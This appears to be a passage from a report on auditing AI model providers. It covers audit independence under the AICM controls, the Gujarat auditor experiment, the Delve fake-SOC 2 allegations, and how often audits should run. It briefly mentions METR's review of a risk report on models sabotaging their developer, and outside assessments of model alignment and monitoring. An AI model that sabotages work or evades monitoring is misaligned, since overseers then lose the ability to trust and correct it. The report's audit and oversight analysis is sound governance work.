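The checks in the AICM's auditing guidelines for model providers do not fully reflect the independence rule. Under A&A-01, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that leadership has approved the audit policy, and gives a chief technology officer (CTO) as an example of someone who could sign it. A CTO often manages the engineers whose work the auditor will examine. Under A&A-06, the Alliance gives machine-learning leads and risk officers as examples of people who should approve plans for fixing what auditors find.

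The Cloud Security Alliance's edition for cloud providers is stricter. Auditors must determine whether the audit charter, the document that gives internal auditors their authority, guarantees independence, impartiality and objectivity (A&A-01), and whether the organisation upholds the independence of its audit programme (A&A-05). The edition for model providers has neither check, although model providers need them at least as much.

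A CTO's signature on the audit policy can help because engineers then know they have to hand over logs and answer questions. They might ignore the same request if it came only from the finance department. The signature undermines independence if it gives the CTO a veto, such as the power to remove the research cluster from the audit plan a month before a release. An external auditor can check for this by asking whether the board has also approved the policy and whether internal audit can start an audit that the CTO opposes.

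Machine-learning leads also have a legitimate role in approving remediation plans, because they know which fixes are feasible and their teams have to carry them out. Suppose an audit finds that 60 researchers can copy the weights. The lead might propose cutting this to 15 and letting the others run the model without access to the files, a change that an auditor would struggle to design alone.

The arrangement fails if the machine-learning lead can also downgrade the finding, keep postponing the deadline or declare the problem solved, because the builders would then be deciding the outcome of their own audit. Under A&A-02, the Alliance guards against part of this by having auditors check that independent auditors have verified earlier fixes. Approval by a risk officer also helps, but only if the officer doesn't work for the lead.

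Under A&A-02 in the cloud edition, auditors determine whether senior management oversees the independence of the assessment process. This is a weakness because senior management at a model provider run by its founders may also set the release dates. The IIA's approach is better because the board protects the auditor's position. Anyone auditing a model provider can use the cloud edition's charter check and also ask when the audit committee last met the head of internal audit without executives present.

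### If only the builders understand the systems

The main objection to independent internal audit is that nobody outside the research team understands the systems well enough to judge them. Training software is often unique to one company and changes every few weeks. An auditor with a finance background might not realise that a training job can save a checkpoint outside the usual store. Schuett accepts that few people know both AI and internal audit, and that methods for auditing frontier AI developers don't yet exist.

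The objection is weaker for audits of security controls than for audits of models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model's behaviour from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls, logging and protection of the weights. It finds that audits of a model need scarce AI specialists, whereas ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to the surrounding systems. For example, an experienced IT auditor can compare a list of permissions with a list of approvals without knowing how a model learns.

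Expertise matters more for a few of the AICM's controls. To judge a company's defences against data poisoning or adversarial attacks, the auditor must know which attacks are plausible and whether the tests were hard enough. Companies have three main ways to supply that knowledge without letting model builders audit their own work.

In every audit, an engineer from the team that built the model should explain the pipeline to the auditor, answer questions and correct factual mistakes in the draft report. The auditor should choose the samples, collect the evidence and write the conclusions. This arrangement takes little extra effort, but the auditor may not notice what the engineer leaves out, so it helps to ask an engineer from another team to review the explanation. The company should also keep the first engineer's corrections in writing, so that a later reader can see whether they changed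 a fact or softened a judgement.

Engineers who rotate into internal audit after building training pipelines know where people take shortcuts. But Gomez and colleagues warn that engineers who become auditors may end up auditing controls they recently helped design, unless the company applies a clear cooling-off period. The IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months.

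An engineer's knowledge of the pipeline may be out of date by the end of a year-long cooling-off period. It would be better to have former training engineers audit inference during that year, and former inference engineers audit training. A cooling-off period also doesn't help if the engineer expects to return to the research team later, because they still have a reason not to upset its manager. The company should therefore decide in advance where the engineer will go next.

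In a co-sourced audit, the company keeps its own head of internal audit and hires outside specialists for particular tasks. Gomez and colleagues conclude that this offers the best balance of independence, technical depth and information security. The head of audit can restrict the most sensitive material to employees and let the specialists work on the rest. A fully outsourced audit requires the company to share more confidential information, and outside firms know less about how its staff work in practice. But outsourcing is quicker to set up, and a young company can bring the work in-house later. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

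Restricting what specialists see protects secrets, but it again leaves the company in control of the evidence. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a pilot that gives Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce closer access to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The pilot could supply expertise that internal auditors lack, but it doesn't replace an internal audit function that also checks routine matters such as the accounts of staff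 who have left. Outside specialists also have a conflict of interest when the company pays them.

Most companies that train their own models would probably do best with a small internal audit team that reports to a board committee. The people who build the models would explain their systems to the auditors, and outside specialists would test the few controls that require deep knowledge of AI. Engineers could rotate into the audit team once it is large enough that they don't have to audit their own work.

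### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett made one of the first detailed arguments that frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable models, need an internal audit function. He expected three benefits:

- Auditors could find risk management that doesn't work, including weak security and safety commitments that staff follow only on paper.
- The board would have a source of information other than the executives it oversees.
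- Employees would have somewhere to report misconduct without going outside the company or through their own managers.

Schuett also acknowledged drawbacks. Internal audit takes up researchers' time and could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers can influence auditors informally, even when the auditors formally report directly to the board. The benefits also depend on whether the auditors are able and willing to find problems. Schuett concluded that these were reasons to design the function carefully and supplement it with outside audits. That seems right, because a company without internal audit faces the same pressures and has fewer people checking for their effects.

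A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 illustrates the worry about management's influence. The company dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, and they were researchers, not internal auditors. Still, auditors who fear for their jobs are unlikely to press an unwelcome finding, which is a good reason for the board to control the dismissal of the head of audit.

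### Which developers have an internal audit function

Schuett, relying on public information, wrote that none of the frontier developers appeared to have an internal audit function at the time. Stelling and colleagues made a more recent count in December 2025, when they scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers. In these public documents, companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models.

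| Developer | Score for internal audit | What the framework offers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | Independent internal audit as part of the company's general governance |
| G42 | 25% | Independent internal audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 25% | Internal compliance reviews and independent validation, but no stated audit function |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Governance reviews, without naming who conducts them |
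| xAI | 10% | Regular reviews of its own compliance, without independent audit |
| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere | 0% | No commitment |

The scores measure what companies have written, and practice may differ. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia all score zero, but Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard for listed companies like these. Their auditors may well examine financial controls and ordinary IT, but the frameworks don't commit them to examining the risks of AI models. Even for Microsoft, Stelling and colleagues could not establish whether internal auditors review AI risks themselves or only check that staff follow procedures.

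OpenAI also scores zero, but its board has a safety and security committee that can review executives' decisions and require reports from them. The board itself can reverse a decision. An internal auditor would therefore have an obvious place to report.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned Nasdaq listing, describes a board on which a trust generally elects the majority of directors. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Two founders, the chief executive and the president, sit on the board. An internal auditor would be better protected by reporting to a committee of directors elected by the trust, because the founders' votes can't remove those directors.

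On this evidence, Microsoft and G42 are the only two of the 12 developers whose frameworks explicitly provide for internal audit, and neither framework shows that the auditors have examined a training cluster. A customer can ask any developer who appoints its head of internal audit, who receives the reports, and when the auditors last examined the systems that train and store its models.

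## Keeping outside auditors independent of the company that pays them

An outside auditor depends on the company for income, even though it doesn't answer to the head of research. The company usually chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor who reports an awkward finding may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Customers who rely on the report have no say in choosing the auditor and rarely learn how much work went into the audit.

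When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the audit can be weaker even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model provider asks three accounting firms to quote for a SOC 2 report. Two of them want eight weeks and access to the training cluster's logs. The other offers to finish in two weeks, working mostly from screenshots, for a third of the price. Most customers will ask only whether the provider has a report, so the provider has a good commercial reason to choose the faster, cheaper firm.

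### Rules for accountants

Only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports, and the AICPA's code of conduct requires them to be independent of the companies they examine. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an article in the AICPA's own magazine, sets out what accountants should do about a relationship that the code doesn't specifically address:

1. They identify anything that threatens their independence, such as relying on one business for most of their clients.
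2. They judge whether the threat is significant.
3. If it is, they apply safeguards and document them.
4. If no safeguard is good enough, they decline the work or stop it.

Being paid by the client doesn't by itself disqualify an accountant. Accountants judge their own independence, so a lot depends on whether a firm is willing to turn away income.

The code also limits what other work accountants can do for a client. They can advise a company on preparing for an examination but can't make management's decisions for it. For example, an accountant may point out that nobody reviews access to the model weights. If the same accountant then designs and runs those reviews, they will be examining their own work later.

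The AICPA relies on peer review to check whether firms follow the standards. Accountants from another firm read a selection of the firm's files, normally every three years, and report any deficiencies. The firm under review usually chooses and pays the reviewer, so peer review has a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

### Rules for certification bodies

Certification bodies follow stricter rules on advice. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for these bodies, they can't offer any consultancy on management systems. If a certification body has carried out a company's internal audits, it normally has to wait two years before certifying the company's management system. Certification bodies also can't suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper if a company hires a particular consultant.

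A national accreditation body checks that certification bodies follow these rules, partly by watching their auditors at work. Accreditation applies to particular standards, so a certification body accredited for ISO/IEC 27001 isn't necessarily accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate from a body without the right accreditation may look much the same, but no authority has checked how that body does this kind of audit.

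For audits of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to these rules, mainly about auditors' competence. The Cloud Security Alliance's requirements for STAR for AI build on that standard and on ISO/IEC 27006-1, its equivalent for information security.

Under all of these rules, the audited company still pays its auditor, chooses it from among the accredited bodies, and can move to another if it dislikes the result.

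### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996, industrial plants in the state of Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. The plants hired private audit firms, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and water.

The scheme already had safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit only 15 plants a year, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

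Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
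2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever they reported.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors received between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

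To compare the two groups, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some of the ordinary plants late in the second year. The ordinary auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. The difference of 29 percentage points is the rate of false reports. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

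The new arrangement cut the rate of false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the terms of the work rather than a better choice of auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with the new arrangement, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

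The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed plants' behavior mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences.

### How far the experiment applies to security audits

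Security audits have the same conflict of interest, since the audited company chooses the auditor and auditors can win work by charging less and checking less. Duflo and colleagues believe all markets for third-party audits share this problem, although they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary professional safeguards can fail badly, but it can't show how often security auditors write false reports.

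Pollution is also easier to check than security controls, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the readings. A model provider may have changed its access list by then, and two competent auditors can disagree about whether a control is well designed. Back-checks of a security audit would therefore work best on preserved evidence, such as logs and saved settings, and on tests with a clear result, such as whether a server rejects an unsigned model.

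Another difference is that the Gujarat reports went to a regulator that could close a plant, while SOC 2 reports mostly go to customers, who may file them without reading the exceptions. If customers don't react to bad reports, more truthful auditors will have less effect on what companies do.

Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. Few firms can audit a training cluster, and a model provider would be reluctant to let in an unfamiliar auditor chosen at random. Auditors also need time to learn new systems. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

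Back-checks would be easier to introduce. For example, the board of a model provider could hire a second firm to repeat 20% of the tests on access to the weights, without telling the first firm which ones. The company would still pay both firms, but the first would risk getting caught if it skipped the work. The benefit of back-checks alone is uncertain, because the researchers made several changes at once and couldn't isolate the effect of each one. They did find that reported pollution rose sharply when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

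### Software vendors and "fast and easy" reports

Companies seeking SOC 2 reports often use software that collects evidence and helps them prepare for the audit. Dozens of vendors sell it, and many also refer customers to accounting firms, so an auditor may depend on a vendor for future clients as well as on the company paying for the current audit.

The software can collect settings from a company's systems automatically, which is quicker than gathering dozens of screenshots and makes it easier to check every account instead of a sample. The vendors argue that they make SOC 2 cheaper and available to more companies.

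In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned about some vendors that promise SOC reports in weeks or even hours. They send the work to networks of often small accounting firms, a few of which may sign very large numbers of reports. Senior accountants in the article worry that such firms tick boxes, rely too much on what the client tells them and reuse the same text. These accountants have an interest in the argument because their firms compete with the cheaper ones, but a buyer can check much of it by comparing reports.

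Two months later, the AICPA's magazine described contract terms between vendors and accountants that could breach the code. According to Journal of Accountancy, they include terms under which:

- the vendor sells the examination as part of a package and sets the accountant's fee
- the vendor sets a fixed deadline, regardless of how much evidence the accountant needs
- the vendor can sit in on discussions between the accountant and the client
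- the accountant has to pay the vendor for access to evidence
- neither side may criticise the other, which could stop the accountant from telling the client about a problem with the software.

Accountants must also disclose referral fees to the client in writing, and they remain responsible for how a vendor advertises their services. An accountant can therefore face consequences if a vendor guarantees a clean report. Such a guarantee is also a warning sign for buyers, because nobody can honestly promise the result of an examination before it starts.

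### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused one of these vendors, Delve, of producing fake audit reports for hundreds of companies. The writer, who claims to have worked for one of Delve's customers, based much of the case on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. Delve denies the accusations.

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2, according to DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*. The main allegations are:

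- **Nearly identical reports.** The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and 492 had the same grammatical mistake.
- **Identical test results.** All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents because there had been none, with the same word missing from the sentence. All 259 also stated that no customer had left and that no important staff roles had changed.
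- **Conclusions before evidence.** Some drafts already contained the tests, their results and the auditor's final opinion, although the customer had not yet supplied a description of its system.
- **Invented evidence.** Delve's software offered customers ready-made records, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place.
- **Auditors who didn't check.** Most customers went to a small group of audit firms that signed whatever Delve had prepared.

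In December, Delve's chief executive told customers that similar claims in an anonymous email were false and that the leaked files were drafts. After the March article, Delve denied producing fake evidence. It said that customers can choose their own auditor, that shared wording is normal because companies adopt standard controls, and that it uses the auditors' templates but doesn't dictate final reports. In a second statement, Delve accused the writer of fabricating claims and choosing screenshots selectively.

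The shared wording is the weakest part of the case, because companies with the same controls will have similar reports and most accounting firms have a house style. The number of reports also overstates the number of customers, since some of the files were tests with random letters in place of a company name.

The identical results are harder to explain. Many small companies go three months without a security incident, but it is very unlikely that none of more than 200 lost a customer or changed an important role in that time. If the leaked files are genuine, the companies' auditors can't have looked closely at those controls.

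The early conclusions would matter less if auditors had later replaced them with their own. DeepDelver compares drafts with final reports for two customers and finds that only a digital signature changed. That is strong evidence about those two reports, but it doesn't show what the auditors did in other cases.

One report described the company's systems in much more detail than the rest did, but according to DeepDelver, its tests and conclusions were the same as theirs. The description alone would have reassured a reader, which is a good reason to compare it with the tests.

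The price should also have worried buyers. DeepDelver's company was first offered SOC 2 for $15,000 and eventually paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by security testers). Even if all the money had gone to the testers, it would have covered only $30 an hour. As in Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work suggests that some of the work isn't being done.

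### What happened after the allegations

On 24 March, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, TechInformed reported. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. Y Combinator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, also reported Delve's removal from the investor's directory. Several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.

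One customer that left was LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many AI models and had used Delve for two security certifications. Shortly before it left, attackers put malware that steals passwords and keys into the open-source version of its software. A company can have a sound audit and still be breached, so the attack doesn't show that LiteLLM's audits were false.

LiteLLM decided to repeat both certifications with Vanta, a competitor of Delve. DigitalToday reported that LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would choose the independent auditor itself. Choosing the auditor mattered more for independence than switching to Vanta, because Vanta, like Delve, is a software vendor. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, chief executive Dholakia likewise presented the search for auditors as a separate step. LiteLLM has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*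 that an independent auditor has validated its new report. The announcement doesn't name the auditor, so a customer should look for the name in the report.

No court or regulator appears to have published a ruling on the allegations against Delve. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the compliance software vendor Captain Compliance, connects Delve with an April 2026 class action against Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies. But that lawsuit accuses Mercor of failing to protect personal data and doesn't establish anything about Delve's reports.

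Companies that relied on the reports could still face consequences. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, at least one listed company reportedly mentioned a report prepared through Delve in its filings with the US securities regulator. A model provider in that position would have to tell its customers that a report they had relied on might be worthless, even if the provider had believed it too.

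### Closer peer review from June 2026

In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers to look more closely at SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers often can't detect copied reports by reading a single file, since one copied report can look reasonable on its own. Reviewers should now ask how the firm uses vendors' software, whether its timetables are realistic and whether it adapts its work to each client.

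If the answers are worrying, the reviewer may select several examinations, often about five, by different partners. The reviewer then compares the reports with one another and with those from the year before. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm didn't plan its work around each client. The reviewer will probably class such examinations as "nonconforming", meaning they seriously fail to meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change how it manages quality, or have an outsider review its finished work.

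From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. For some reviews, an expert also re-examines the reviewer's work. This is American accounting's nearest equivalent to the back-checks in Gujarat, although the expert normally examines the accountant's files and doesn't repeat tests on the client's systems.

Comparing reports should catch audit firms that copy and paste, but it will be less effective against a firm that varies the wording and still accepts whatever evidence it receives. Software can now rewrite a template in a different style for every client, so reviewers will also need to trace some test results back to the original logs.

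### Who counts as an auditor under the White House accord

The same questions now apply to audits of AI safety. In September 2026, several large AI companies signed a White House accord committing them to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

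Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helps design a developer's safeguards, then agrees to a narrow scope for assessing them and writes a favourable report. She proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, and independent review of the evaluators' work. Evaluators should also be free to report findings that the developer disputes.

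Schellman sells such audits, as the article discloses, and its accreditations would be worth more if the rules required them. The gap is still real, but this interest is a reason to consider each of her proposals separately. Disclosing conflicts costs little and gives no firm an advantage. Compulsory accreditation would favour established audit firms and could exclude small technical groups, such as METR, that aren't set up as accountants or certification bodies.

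Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and audit professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. She also warns that costly requirements could shut out smaller developers. A sensible rule would hold everyone to the same independence requirements but vary the required qualifications by task.

### How to judge an auditor

Whoever hires an auditor should make these checks before signing a contract. A customer who receives the report can ask the same questions.

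| What to check | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or accreditation | The accounting firm's state licence, or the certification body's accreditation for the exact standard | The name on the licence differs from the name on the report |
| Peer-review result (accountants) | The latest peer-review report and whether it covered SOC 2 work | The firm refuses to share it, or it lists deficiencies without a plan to fix them |
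| Other fees | All payments between the auditor, the company and any software vendor in the past two years | A vendor sets the audit fee, or supplies most of the auditor's clients |
| Who set the scope | The first proposal, the final scope and the reasons for any changes | The auditor accepted the company's scope without asking about training systems |
| AI competence | The names and experience of the people who will do the work | The AI expert appears in the sales meeting but not in the audit plan |
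| Capacity | The number of reports issued last year and the number of staff who do the testing | The figures leave a day or less for each report |
| Tests | A sample report with the client's name removed | The tests don't match the system description |

The capacity check divides the examiners' total working days by the number of reports their firm issues. Five examiners who each work 220 days a year have 1,100 working days. If their firm issues 1,000 reports a year, they have about one day for each, which isn't enough to examine even a small company properly.

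To judge an auditor's AI competence, the buyer can ask how the auditor would test whether the company's servers reject an altered model. This question is more useful than a list of qualifications, and a good answer will involve trying to load an altered model. An auditor who would only read the policy on model signing may be suitable for auditing the company's office systems but not its models.

If the company uses compliance software, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends asking the vendor what the auditor can see and at what stage. The auditor should also confirm in writing that it designed its own tests and received no conclusions in advance. Customers can then choose five to ten controls at random and ask for the evidence behind them.

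A committee of the model provider's board should make the final choice of auditor and approve the fee. The security team can help judge the candidates' technical skills, but it shouldn't be able to dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes. If the provider changes auditors soon after a critical report, customers should ask why and request both the earlier report and the new one.

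## How often to audit and what triggers an early re-audit

A model provider can open a cluster, change hosts and release several models between audits. The AICM therefore combines a yearly audit with extra ones after important changes, but each company has to decide which changes count as important.

### The two timing rules in the AICM

A&A-02 requires a yearly assessment, and A&A-03 requires additional ones according to the company's risk-based plans and "in response to significant changes or emerging risks". A provider that opens a training cluster in March may therefore need to have it assessed before the usual December audit.

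The clause on significant changes is fairly new to the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM). When the Cloud Security Alliance explained the audit controls in February 2025, the CCM was at version 4.0 and A&A-03 covered only risk-based plans. The control text in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) shows that version 4.1 added the clause. The STAR registry still accepts assessments under version 4.0, so some companies' auditors may never have asked about significant changes.

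"Annually" can also be read as once per calendar year, which would allow a company to have one audit in January 2026 and the next in December 2027, 23 months later. The company's audit policy should set a maximum gap between audits, and customers can ask for the same limit in their contracts.

An extra assessment under A&A-03 can reasonably be a short test of the affected controls, since A&A-03 doesn't require repeating the whole annual audit each time. Internal auditors can carry out the test if they are independent of the teams concerned. The Cloud Security Alliance also advises providers to set the frequency by each system's risk and to prioritize systems that handle sensitive data, make autonomous decisions or face the public. For example, a provider might test access to the model weights every quarter and its documentation templates once a year.

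The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that a cloud host updates its yearly audit plan after significant changes. A host could pass that check by adding a new cluster to next year's plan before assessing it. The specification calls for an assessment, so the auditor should also ask when it took place.

### The three-year ISO cycle

An ISO certificate normally lasts three years. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, sets out the cycle:

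1. The certification body completes the initial audit and issues the certificate.
2. It carries out the first surveillance audit within 12 months of that decision, and at least one in each calendar year until the year of recertification.
3. Before the certificate expires, it audits the whole management system again, and a new cycle begins.

A surveillance audit is smaller than the initial one. The auditors always review certain items, such as the company's internal audits, earlier nonconformities and recent changes, but they test only some of the other areas on each visit. They might examine the training cluster during the initial audit and not return to it until recertification. The certificate would remain valid even though no outside auditor had tested the cluster's access controls for almost three years.

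A provider that relies on surveillance audits to meet A&A-02 should ask for the certification body's three-year audit plan. The provider's internal auditors can then test the training systems in years when the certification body doesn't.

The certification body can carry out a special audit between scheduled visits if the company wants to extend the certificate's scope, or at short notice after a complaint or major change. The company must report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or new sites. The certification body relies on these reports to decide whether a change can wait until the next scheduled visit.

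ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 also require a new risk assessment when a company proposes a significant change or one occurs. An auditor can compare these assessments with the changes the company made. If a provider moved its model weights to a new storage system in May and has no risk assessment from around that time, it probably didn't consider whether the move needed an audit either.

### SOC 2 periods and bridge letters

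A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but customers generally expect a new one every year. A Type 2 report usually covers between three and 12 months. Companies often choose a short period for the first report, so that they can show it to customers sooner, and then move to 12 months. Each period should begin the day after the previous one ended, so that no days go unaudited.

The accountant needs several weeks after the period ends to finish testing and write the report. Customers who want more recent information can ask for a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, in which the company's management states whether its controls have changed materially since the period ended. Bridge letters usually cover about three months. The period covered by OpenAI's current report ends in June 2026, so a customer who reads it in early December would need a letter covering more than five months.

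A bridge letter is no better as evidence than a self-assessment, because the accountant doesn't test anything for it. Management decides what counts as material, so a provider could open a training cluster and honestly write that nothing material had changed in its API service. Customers will learn more if they ask management to state in the letter whether, since the report, the company has added any place that stores full weights, changed its cloud host, or discovered unauthorised access.

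### How long a new cluster can go unreported

Suppose a provider's SOC 2 reports cover calendar years and appear each 15 February. The provider opens a training cluster on 1 March 2026.

| Date | What happens | Newest report a customer can read |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2026 | The accountant issues the report on 2025 | 2025 |
| 1 March 2026 | The cluster opens | 2025 |
| 31 December 2026 | The reporting period ends, after ten months of training | 2025 |
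| 15 February 2027 | The accountant issues the report on 2026 | 2026 |

The cluster first appears in a report 351 days after it opens, and only if the provider has included it in the audit's scope.

The delay depends on the length of the reporting period, *T*, and the time the accountant needs afterwards, *L*. It is *T* + *L* for a system that opens on the first day of the period, and averages *T*/2 + *L* for one that opens on a random day.

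| Reporting period | Longest delay | Average delay | Delay for the cluster opened on 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.5 months | 7.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 6 months | 7.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |

A cluster that opens late in the year appears in a report sooner, but with less evidence. If it opens on 1 December 2026, the report the following February covers one month of records, which may not include a quarterly access review. The first report to cover a full year of operation comes out in February 2028.

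Short projects are harder to audit. If the provider rents a cluster in March, trains a model and returns the machines at the end of May, the report appears more than eight months after the cluster closes. The accountant can still examine saved logs and approvals, but can't test whether an unsigned model will load because the provider no longer has the machines. The provider should arrange that test while the cluster is running.

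Moving to six-month reports roughly halves the delay, but it adds staff work and costs more. A cheaper option is a Type 1 examination of the new cluster alone, which can show within weeks whether its controls are well designed. The provider can also hire an accountant for agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant runs a fixed list of tests and reports the results without an overall opinion. A customer worried about stolen weights could ask for five or six such tests of the new cluster.

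### Faster models and unchanged controls

AI models can improve a great deal while a customer waits for the next report. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, and about ninefold in the 351 days between the opening of the cluster and the first report on it.

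Earlier in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated the same yearly rate from METR's data, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

METR's figures don't show that yearly audits are now far too rare, because they measure what models can do, while an access control depends on who can read a file. If the same 12 people can read the weights store and the same software checks every signature, putting a more capable model in the store doesn't weaken last year's evidence about those controls. Increasing the number of audits in line with capability would also be impractical, since one audit in 2026 would become ten in 2027 and 100 in 2028, or about two a week.

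Capability does affect audits indirectly. A more capable model's weights are more attractive to thieves, and attackers can use better models in their attacks. A control that was strong enough for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's, even if it operates as before. Companies also tend to give more capable agents more access to their systems, which changes the controls themselves, and the auditor then needs to test the new permissions.

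### What counts as a significant change

The Cloud Security Alliance mentions possible triggers under several controls:

- **New architectures.** Under A&A-02, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that yearly audits include material changes, such as a new model architecture.
- **Updates, retraining and changed use.** Under A&A-03, auditors check that the company's policies specify which changes to a model trigger an audit, and these are the examples given.
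- **New deployments, regulation and incidents.** In its advice to providers on A&A-03, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends on-demand assessments after a new model deployment, a regulatory update or a security incident.
- **Platform migration.** Under AIS-01, auditors check that a company reviews its application security policies after moving to another platform. This is a review of policies, but the same event is an obvious reason to consider an audit.

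None of these triggers has a threshold. A provider that retrains some of its models nightly would need daily audits if it took the list literally, while another could decide that no single update is significant and always wait for the annual audit.

Companies therefore have to write their own thresholds for an early re-audit. According to Open Security Architecture's *RA-04 Risk Assessment Update*, the guidance for a US government control once called for specific, documented criteria for significant change. NIST, the US standards agency, has since withdrawn the control and moved its content into a broader one on risk assessment. Written criteria are still useful because an auditor can compare them with what the company did.

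The criteria for an early re-audit should describe changes to controls and access, such as "a new location stores a full copy of the weights". The size of a model update is a poor guide to either kind of change. "A major new model version" is not a usable criterion because the company chooses its own version numbers.

A provider can also gradually exceed its own thresholds for an early re-audit. Ten teams might each give three more people access to the model weights, with no single request large enough to trigger a re-audit. Every quarter, the provider should therefore compare its systems with their state at the last audit, not just with their state a week earlier.

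Someone outside the research team should decide whether a change is significant, or at least review the decision. Research managers know most about the change, but they lose time if it leads to an audit. The company should also record decisions to take no action, so that the annual auditor can sample them.

Emerging risks can justify a test even when the provider has changed nothing. For example, if researchers find a way to hide a program in a file format that everyone had considered safe, the provider's last successful test of MDS-13 now provides little assurance.

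### How FedRAMP sorts changes

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has more detailed rules on changes. They were written for cloud services in general, but model providers can borrow the categories. Under the rules launched in June 2026, set out in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider first decides whether a change is significant and then works through four categories in order. The table's definitions of "adaptive" and "transformative" come from a 2025 FedRAMP draft, and its examples show how a model provider might apply the categories.

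| Category | Meaning | Example at a model provider |
|---|---|---|
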